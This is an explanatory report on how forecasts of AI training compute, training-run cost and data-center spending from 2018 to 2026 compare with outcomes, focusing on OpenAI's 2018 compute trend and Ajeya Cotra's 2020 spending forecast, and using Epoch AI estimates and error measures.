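# How forecasts of AI training compute, training cost and data-center spending turned out, 2018 to 2026

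## What was forecast, how the outcomes are known and how errors are measured

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of text, images or other data. The largest runs have grown several-fold a year since about 2010, and their cost and electricity use have also risen. Since 2018 many people have tried to predict how far this growth would go. Researchers extrapolated trends in computation, and participants in forecasting tournaments and on prediction platforms estimated the probability of reaching particular thresholds. Executives announced spending plans, while financial analysts, scenario writers and electricity planners projected data-center construction. Many of the target dates have passed, so those forecasts can now be compared with what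 happened.

Comparing the forecasts with outcomes takes some care because they concern quantities with similar names but very different sizes. The most important quantity is the computation used in the largest training runs, which developers usually keep secret.

### Training compute and how outsiders estimate it

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP in the final run that produced it, excluding earlier experiments and any computation from customers' later use. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) put the cost of a run of 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

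Rahman and the other two work at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 whose public database is the source of most of the outcomes below. Epoch enters a developer's own figure where one exists. Otherwise it uses two main methods. *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, explains them with worked examples.

One method counts the operations. A language model consists of parameters (the adjustable numbers) and learns from tokens (words or pieces of words). Passing one token through the model costs about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

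training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. For the largest of them, with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's list. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

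The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. OpenAI disclosed that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. That comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30%. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the utilization figure is often a guess.

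When developers disclose neither kind of detail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. Epoch checked this method by hiding known values and re-estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

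### The largest known runs

The table lists runs that were among the largest known when they came out, with compute figures from Epoch's list.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Published details; within about 3x |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Published details; within about 3x |
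| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Secondhand reports of hardware and duration; nominally within 31x |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Partial hardware details combined with test scores; low precision |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Company statements; an earlier estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate; an earlier one was 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
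| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 on vague company statements; significant uncertainty |

A single Nvidia H100, the chip now commonly used as a standard of comparison, would take about 16,000 years at peak speed to perform Grok 4's total training compute. Grok 4 may no longer hold the record. Parekh cites an October 2026 New York Times figure, based on Epoch's estimates, of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice Grok 4's total. New flagship models don't always use more training compute than their predecessors, and GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

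The ranges of 3x and 31x come from Epoch's confidence labels, which stand for 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 31. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch's criteria. Confident requires specific technical details from a reliable source, Likely rests on evidence such as a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast, and Speculative is a best guess. Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry. Taken literally, that label puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4's. The actual uncertainty is probably much smaller. Each label covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size together and reflects the least certain of the three, so the compute figure can be more certain than its label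 implies.

Revisions also show how uncertain the estimates are. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 more than tripled after mid-2025, while the one for Grok 3 fell by about a quarter. The largest change was to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. In 2024 Rahman and colleagues described it as one of the first two models above 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch's later list has it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, lower by a factor of more than 150. The choice of figure changes the slope of any trend fitted through the late 2010s.

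Many training-compute figures are estimates because the leading laboratories stopped publishing enough information to calculate them. OpenAI published enough for GPT-3 in 2020 but not for GPT-4 in 2023, and the other leading laboratories made the same change. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to disclose the figure routinely, but had little success with the leading developers. By April 2024 Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that threshold but lacked confirmed details, including Anthropic's Claude 3. Epoch's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP has no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch took the total directly from the developer's announcement for only one model, Inflection-2, which came from a much smaller company.

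Some of the estimates also depend on each other. Epoch derived the compute of Mistral Large from the cost of its training run, and bounded that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet using comments from Anthropic that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A forecast of compute and a forecast of cost can therefore be checked against the same evidence. Epoch warns against using compute figures estimated from test scores to study how compute affects test scores. This warning matters for any comparison between forecasts of AI's inputs and forecasts of its abilities.

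### What a run costs, and what it doesn't include

"The cost of training" can mean at least four things, so a forecaster may look badly wrong to a reader who has a different meaning in mind.

The narrowest measure of training cost is the price of the final run alone. There are two ways to calculate it. Cloud-rental cost is what the run would cost at market prices for rented chips. Amortized cost spreads the hardware's purchase price over its useful life, charges the run for the portion it uses, and adds energy. Epoch AI calculated both for Grok 4, starting from an estimated 246 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour). At $1.90 to $2.20 per hour, rental comes to about $490 million. Amortized cost is also about $490 million, including $25 million to $62 million for 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The two methods can differ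 more than this because rental prices move with the market. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for rental prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

Both results are only as accurate as the estimate of H100-hours. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a little above the usual range. xAI may have done part of the training in a faster, less precise number format, or the estimate of either FLOP or H100-hours may be somewhat off.

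A cluster costs far more than a single training run, because the chips can be used again after the run ends. The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch's estimate. A run of 246 million H100-hours would occupy it for about 15 days. The data center cost about 70 times as much as such a run would, so a forecast of a $35 billion training cluster is not a forecast of a $35 billion training run. Similarly, the largest data center in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

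Companies also use compute for research around the final run, including small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. They found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP may well be higher, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a carefully tuned final run. A company's total compute spending is larger still, because it includes serving customers. Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

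Capital expenditure, or capex, is the broadest measure and covers everything a company spends on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Forecasts of AI spending often use the capex of the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers, because they publish it every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But their capex also pays for ordinary cloud servers and, at Amazon, for warehouses, and it leaves out the 29% of AI capacity that belongs to other companies. Even spending on AI hardware, which Epoch puts at close to $1 trillion a year, is a poor guide to the size of training runs, because Epoch judges that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

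### Growth rates and doubling times

Some forecasters state growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly multiple. The conversion is

yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A doubling time of 3.4 months gives 2^3.53, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. A doubling time of 5.2 months gives about fivefold growth, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports for the largest language models since 2020. A doubling time of six months gives fourfold growth. A third convention counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and fivefold growth is 0.7 of these a year.

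Training costs rise more slowly than training compute because each dollar buys more computation every year. Epoch estimates that costs rise 3.5-fold a year and compute fivefold. At those rates, costs would rise 525-fold over five years and compute 3,125-fold, so a forecaster can get one right and the other quite wrong.

### Two measures of error

The error factor is the forecast divided by the outcome. A value of 2 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half.

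Epoch AI supplies numbers for an example. In 2024 its researchers asked how well a constant growth rate, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, would have predicted Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. Fourfold growth a year gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their estimate of the actual figure was 5 × 10²⁵, so the error factor is 0.8. (They did this after the fact, with growth rates fitted to data that included the outcome, so it illustrates the arithmetic and is no test of foresight.)

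An error factor of 0.8 is excellent for a quantity that grew 167-fold, and poor for one that hardly moved. The share of growth missed corrects for this:

share of growth missed = log(outcome ÷ forecast) ÷ log(outcome ÷ starting value)

Here that share is log(1.25) ÷ log(167), or about 4%. If a company's capex rose from $100 billion to $150 billion when analysts had expected $120 billion, the error factor would again be 0.8, but the analysts would have missed log(1.25) ÷ log(1.5), or 55%, of the growth. A forecast of no change scores 100%, and a forecast that is too high scores below zero. For example, fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would have put Gemini Ultra at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for an error factor of 1.6 and a share of −9%. The measure depends on the choice of starting value and becomes meaningless when the outcome is close to that value.

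Errors in a growth rate multiply every year. If the truth is fivefold growth, forecasts made at other rates have these error factors:

| Forecast growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 4.5x | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 5.5x | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| 6x | 1.20 | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| 11.5x | 2.30 | 12.2 | 64 |

If compute grows fivefold a year, a forecast of fourfold growth is 20% too low after one year and too low by a factor of three after five. Epoch's margin of error for its best-documented compute figures is also a factor of three, so even after five years a single training run is barely enough to distinguish the two rates. The 11.5-fold rate would be too high by a factor of 64 after five years. That is larger than even the factor of 31 that Epoch allows for "Speculative" figures, so measurement error alone would be unlikely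 to explain it.

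## The 2018 estimate that training compute doubles every 3.4 months

The 11.5-fold annual growth rate in the last table comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). In this May 2018 blog post, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how much computation the best-known AI systems since 2012 had used, and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. If that rate had continued from the biggest run of 2017, the largest run by July 2025 would have used about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run at that date used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

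### What OpenAI measured and what it predicted

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems, from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that popularized deep learning in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in late 2017. They chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. They used the same two estimation methods as Epoch and aimed to be accurate within a factor of 2 or 3.

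The post's unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips (GPUs) for five or six days, which comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 320,000 times as much as AlexNet's, in line with the post's headline figure of 300,000. The increase amounts to 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, so these two points alone give nearly the same doubling time as the fitted line.

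The post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded that figure a day after publication. OpenAI later changed it to 3.4. The change makes little difference over one year (11.5-fold growth instead of 10.8-fold), but it makes the extrapolation to July 2025 1.7 times as large.

Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. With enough economic incentive, they thought, it could last "several more years". They also wrote that cost would eventually limit it, and that past trends can't show how long growth will last. Their reason for calling absolute limits "far away" was weaker than it looked. The largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, but at tenfold growth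 a year a gap of that size closes in five or six years, or a little later if chips get cheaper.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, went further. He told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2018 that OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for another five years on proven hardware. He compared past growth to a phone battery that had gone from lasting a day to lasting 800 years, and said that five years later it would last 100 million years. (His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is milder, and ties the five years only to "substantial increases in compute each year".)

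Brockman's spoken forecast can be checked against GPT-4. Going from 800 years to 100 million years is a 125,000-fold increase, which, starting from AlphaGo Zero, implies 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2023. GPT-4, released that March, used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 950. Even if GPT-4's true figure were at the top of Epoch's nominal range, the forecast would have been too high by a factor of 30.

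### How far the extrapolation missed

The size of the error depends on whether the extrapolation starts from AlphaGo Zero, which held the record, or from the fitted line, which was far lower. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the line. They found that a training run on the line would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day OpenAI released GPT-3, which used 3,640. The table extrapolates from both starting points at a 3.4-month doubling time, with the error factors in brackets.

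| Date and model | Outcome (FLOP) | Extended from AlphaGo Zero | Extended from Lohn and Musser's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 8.9 × 10²⁵ (290) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ (5.5) |
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁸ (4,400) | 1.8 × 10²⁷ (84) |
| July 2025, Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10³¹ (55,000) | 5.3 × 10²⁹ (1,100) |

The trend implied that compute would grow 550-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, but it only roughly doubled. By July 2025 the trend implied 27 doublings, and fewer than 12 had happened, so it overestimated the number of doublings by 136%. Lohn and Musser's version of the trend is about 50 times closer to actual compute throughout. Its error for GPT-3 is not much larger than the uncertainty in the data, but by 2025 it is also far off.

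Training compute grew far more slowly than forecast, even using Epoch's revised figure for AlphaGo Zero of 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Growth from that figure to GPT-3 was about 480-fold, almost exactly on trend, but AlphaGo Zero did not hold the record under that figure. OpenAI's own calculations put Google's 2016 translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days, or 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. A 3.4-month doubling time would have multiplied that several thousandfold by May 2020, but GPT-3 used only about 45 times as much compute.

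### Why the line was too steep

Fifteen data points is a small sample for estimating a growth rate. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022 (95% interval 4.9 to 6.7 months), or grew 4.3-fold a year.

They also refitted OpenAI's own period, September 2012 to December 2017, using 31 systems, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI hadn't made an arithmetical mistake. But the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, or from twentyfold to fourfold growth a year. Even with twice as many systems as OpenAI had, the data from before 2018 weren't enough to distinguish the 3.4-month trend from the much slower one that a longer series showed.

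The same team found a doubling time of 4.5 months for the period after 2017, compared with 3.7 months for 2012–2017. The doubling time for the two periods combined is longer than either, at 5.7 months, because the second trend line starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends. The 2012–2017 line had finished well above the compute most of the field was using.

Game-playing systems are a large part of the reason. A reader commenting on Sevilla and colleagues' *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* (2022) pointed out that AlphaGo Master, in January 2017, had used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system in their data. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master that October. Two such high points make the trend line steeper when they come at the end of the data, and make subsequent growth look slow once later models are added. When Sevilla and colleagues removed both from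 their record-setting models of 2016 to 2022, the fit improved from an R² of 0.66 to 0.93 (1 would be a perfect line). Epoch AI left them out of its preferred frontier trend in 2024, on the grounds that most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to describe the data as two trends, with a separate class of very large, corporate-funded models splitting off in late 2015. On this view, OpenAI's line mixed the two classes, so the jump between them looked like fast growth. This is plausible, but they picked out the large models by eye before choosing a statistical threshold, and they said they weren't confident in the distinction. Epoch has since replaced it with a simple top ten by training compute.

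The record was also a poor guide to how fast compute was growing in smaller training runs. An appendix to OpenAI's 2018 post, on the page now headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, lists then-recent results that used little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Less than three years later, GPT-3 used about 41,000 times as much, which is faster growth than OpenAI's trend, though the rate itself means little because the two points are hand-picked. The compute used for language models was growing very quickly from a low base while game-playing systems held the record, and the record barely moved until language models reached it.

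The other problem is where the growth before 2018 came from. OpenAI's worked examples allow a rough breakdown. Google's neural architecture search, an automated hunt for better network designs, used about 5,300 times AlexNet's compute by the chip-time method:

- 400 times as many chips (800 instead of 2)
- 5 times as many days (28 instead of 5.5)
- 2.7 times the speed per chip

Most of the increase came from using more chips at once. A laboratory that already owns hundreds of GPUs can go from using two to using 800 without building anything, but it can only do this once, because another 400-fold increase would have taken 320,000 chips. Epoch similarly, though tentatively, suggests that growth slowed because early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, while developers needed large dedicated clusters to go beyond about 10²² FLOP. A global chip shortage from 2020 may also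 have contributed.

### The warnings about cost, and when the trend ended

Carey's post appeared in July 2018, two months after OpenAI's. At the rate OpenAI reported, compute grew tenfold in just under a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. A company willing to spend $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years, until 2022 or early 2023. The US government could sustain it for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. A thousandfold improvement from specialized chips would add three or four more years, which gave Carey an outer limit of ten years.

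Carey presented these as upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner. It stopped long before any training run approached them. Grok 4's training run in 2025 cost about $490 million, a fortieth of Carey's limit for a company. Although cost doesn't explain why the record stalled in 2018, it would have prevented the old rate from resuming for long. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the run that the trend implied for July 2025 would have cost $27 trillion. OpenAI's total spending on compute rose from roughly $30 million in 2017 to a projected $50 billion in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). That works out at 2.3-fold growth a year.

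Ben Garfinkel made a more general argument in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a 2018 guest post that he revised in February 2019. He argued that if people had been underestimating the growth of compute, they had also been overestimating how much progress each unit of compute produced and how long the growth could last. He cited Carey's end date and didn't give his own. He was right that the growth was less sustainable than it looked.

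The slowdown was visible by 2021. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the record for training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lyzhov concluded that the trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. That is the most accurate date any of the critics gave, though Lyzhov had hindsight. If anything, the date was slightly late, because AlphaGo Zero had come out seven months before OpenAI's post.

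The conclusion depended on shaky estimates. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system, at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a commenter objected that this figure would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov replied that the calculation had probably misread DeepMind's description by assuming all 600 agents trained for the full 14 days. Another reader then found a mistake in Lyzhov's figure and lowered it from 2 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²². The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest.

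When Lohn and Musser published their analysis in January 2022, a training run on the trend line would already have cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. They calculated that the cost would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 training a single model would require every AI chip in every data center for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken.

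The second possibility was correct, as Lohn and Musser's own comparison with GPT-3 suggested. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with that comparison. Their predictions were less accurate. They expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on scaling up, and saw the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips as arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Fourteen months after the report, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used nearly 70 times GPT-3's training compute. Compute for the largest training runs had gone back to growing about four- to fivefold a year, far slower than OpenAI's 2018 trend but much faster than Lohn and Musser's report suggested.

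## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2025

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, predicted in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. She supported this forecast with OpenAI's 2018 trend, which had already ended by then. The largest known run of 2025, Grok 4, cost about half what she predicted, which is a good result for a forecast that started from runs costing about $1 million. Cotra also forecast algorithmic progress (the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance), but was wrong by a far larger factor.

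### How Cotra built the forecast

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, by analogy with the human brain and its evolution. Her estimate was a probability distribution covering more than 20 orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out.

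She then forecast three inputs and combined them like this:

compute available = dollars spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar

compute needed = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ algorithmic gains since 2020

The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution in which the compute needed is no more than the compute available. Rohin Shah's summary of the report in the Alignment Newsletter gives the resulting median as 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

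Cotra started from AlphaStar, whose final training run she estimated had cost about $1 million, the most for any published system. She guessed that companies had already spent $2 million to $8 million on models they hadn't released. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would require spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, also cites a conservative case of $300 million. Cotra argued that companies would pay for runs of a few hundred million dollars because of promising research results, even with little or no revenue.

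Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow 10–50% of their market value, so she thought one of them might spend hundreds of billions on a transformative project by 2040, including about $100 billion on the final training run. Spending would have to double roughly every two years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, though her model used a doubling time of 2.5 years. Spending would eventually level off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a cap she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

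To estimate compute per dollar, Cotra took the rental price of a V100 chip, about $1 an hour, and assumed that training ran at a third of peak speed. At the V100's peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and her figure for 2020 was 10¹⁷. She expected compute per dollar to double every 2.5 years, a little faster than in the 2010s, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025. She thought the older, faster trend deserved some weight because it had lasted longer, and she expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning (a factor of three from moving less data around and two from less precise arithmetic). She considered her compute-per-dollar figures the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers.

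Cotra said she had given algorithmic progress the least attention. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that this was too fast for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark with a clear score, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model for them to improve on. She therefore lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, or 1.2- to 1.4-fold progress a year.

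### The spending forecast against Grok 4

The table compares Cotra's forecasts for 2025 with Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost an estimated $490 million to train, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. For spending and total compute, the share of growth missed is measured from AlphaStar ($1 million and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP).

| Forecast for 2025 | Forecast | Outcome | Error factor | Share of growth missed |
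|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, central case | $1 billion | $490 million | 2.0 | −12% |
| Largest run, conservative case | $300 million | $490 million | 0.61 | 8% |
| FLOP per dollar, 2020 version | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 40% |
| FLOP per dollar, 2022 version | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 | see below |
| Compute of largest run, 2020 version | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.8 | 3% |
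| Compute of largest run, 2022 version | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.6 | −25% |
| Algorithmic gain since 2020 | 3.7-fold | about 240-fold | 0.015 | 76% |

The central forecast was twice the actual spending, and the conservative forecast was about 40% too low. At Cotra's six-month doubling time, the central forecast's error equals only six months of growth. Starting from her $8 million for unreleased models changes the shares only slightly, to −17% and 12%.

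Cotra's figure was in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so Grok 4 cost about $390 million in 2020 dollars, which makes her central forecast about 2.5 times too high. Her forecast also covered models that are never released, so an unreleased model that cost more to train than Grok 4 would bring the outcome closer to $1 billion. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra would have cost close to $1 billion, so the billion-dollar run may have come about a year late.

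Cotra's forecasts for the years in between were much less accurate. She thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. But the most expensive run in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, whose data cover only known models up to 2022, was Google's Minerva at $3.27 million. Other estimates for that period go up to about $10 million. Spending was so far behind her path in 2022 that the forecast would have looked like a failure, but it then caught up, growing roughly 50- to 150-fold in about three years.

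In August 2022, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report (quoted by Hadshar). The revision was in the right direction, since no known run reached $1 billion in 2025. But her reason, a sharp fall in technology shares, was a poor one, because AI spending then rose enormously. She didn't give a new central figure, so the revision can't be scored exactly. Moving all the way to her conservative $300 million would have cut the error from a factor of 2.0 to 1.6. A much bigger cut would have made the forecast less accurate, and the superforecasters who predicted $35 million for 2024 that same year were indeed much too low.

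It is too early to judge the slowdown Cotra expected after 2025. There was little sign of one before then. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the cost of the leading AI supercomputer had doubled roughly every year, although that is the cost of a whole cluster, and Cotra was forecasting the cost of single training runs.

### Why the 2022 compute-per-dollar figure was worse than the original

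In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra also raised her compute-per-dollar estimate for 2020 nearly tenfold. She made three corrections:

- The A100, released just after her report, offered 2 to 3 times as much compute per dollar as the V100.
- Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental price she had used.
- Utilization had risen from about a third to about a half.

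Together these give 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or a factor of 9.4. She didn't change the growth rate, so the 2025 figure rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

Each correction sounds reasonable, but together they moved the estimate further from Grok 4's 10¹⁸. Her revised figure for 2020 was 9.4 × 10¹⁷, nearly the compute per dollar that xAI got five years later, which is why the table gives no share of growth missed. At the speed Epoch's figures imply for Grok 4, xAI would have had to pay about 53 cents per H100-hour to reach 3.8 × 10¹⁸, roughly a quarter of Epoch's rental estimate.

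The most likely cause of the error is the discount for large companies. Epoch's cost estimate for Grok 4 is about the same whether xAI rented or owned its chips, which is inconsistent with a 2.5-fold discount. Without the discount, the 2022 forecast would have been 1.5 × 10¹⁸, only 1.5 times too high. Using chips newer than the H100 would probably also bring the outcome closer to Cotra's figure. The 2022 revision looked good by a different measure. Hadshar used an Epoch estimate of hardware price-performance available in 2023 and concluded that Cotra's 2022 figure was bound to be more accurate than the superforecasters' lower one.

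Cotra's model multiplies spending by compute per dollar to get total training compute, and the 2020 forecast of that total was very close. A billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated compute per dollar, and the errors nearly cancelled, partly by luck. After the 2022 correction, the errors no longer cancelled, and the forecast of total compute was 7.6 times too high.

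### Algorithmic progress

In her 2022 update, Cotra argued that growing investment would speed up research on both hardware and software, but she didn't simply raise the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter who had heard that newer data suggested efficiency doubled every year asked whether she still assumed it took 2.5 years. According to Hadshar, by December 2022 Epoch estimated a doubling time of 0.75 years, or 2.5-fold progress a year. The later reviews of Cotra's forecast use Epoch's figure of about threefold a year.

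Cotra's forecast of 1.3-fold progress a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain over five years. Actual progress of threefold a year compounds to about 240-fold, so her forecast was too low by a factor of about 65. At the growth rates she assumed for the years after 2025, about 2.3-fold a year for all three inputs together, closing that gap would take five years.

Her adjustment for narrow benchmarks explains only a small part of the error. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, she would have forecast about a 13-fold gain, still 18 times too low. In his February 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the most advanced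 models still had plenty of room for better methods. Cotra expected progress on harder, more general problems to be slower than on ImageNet, but it was faster.

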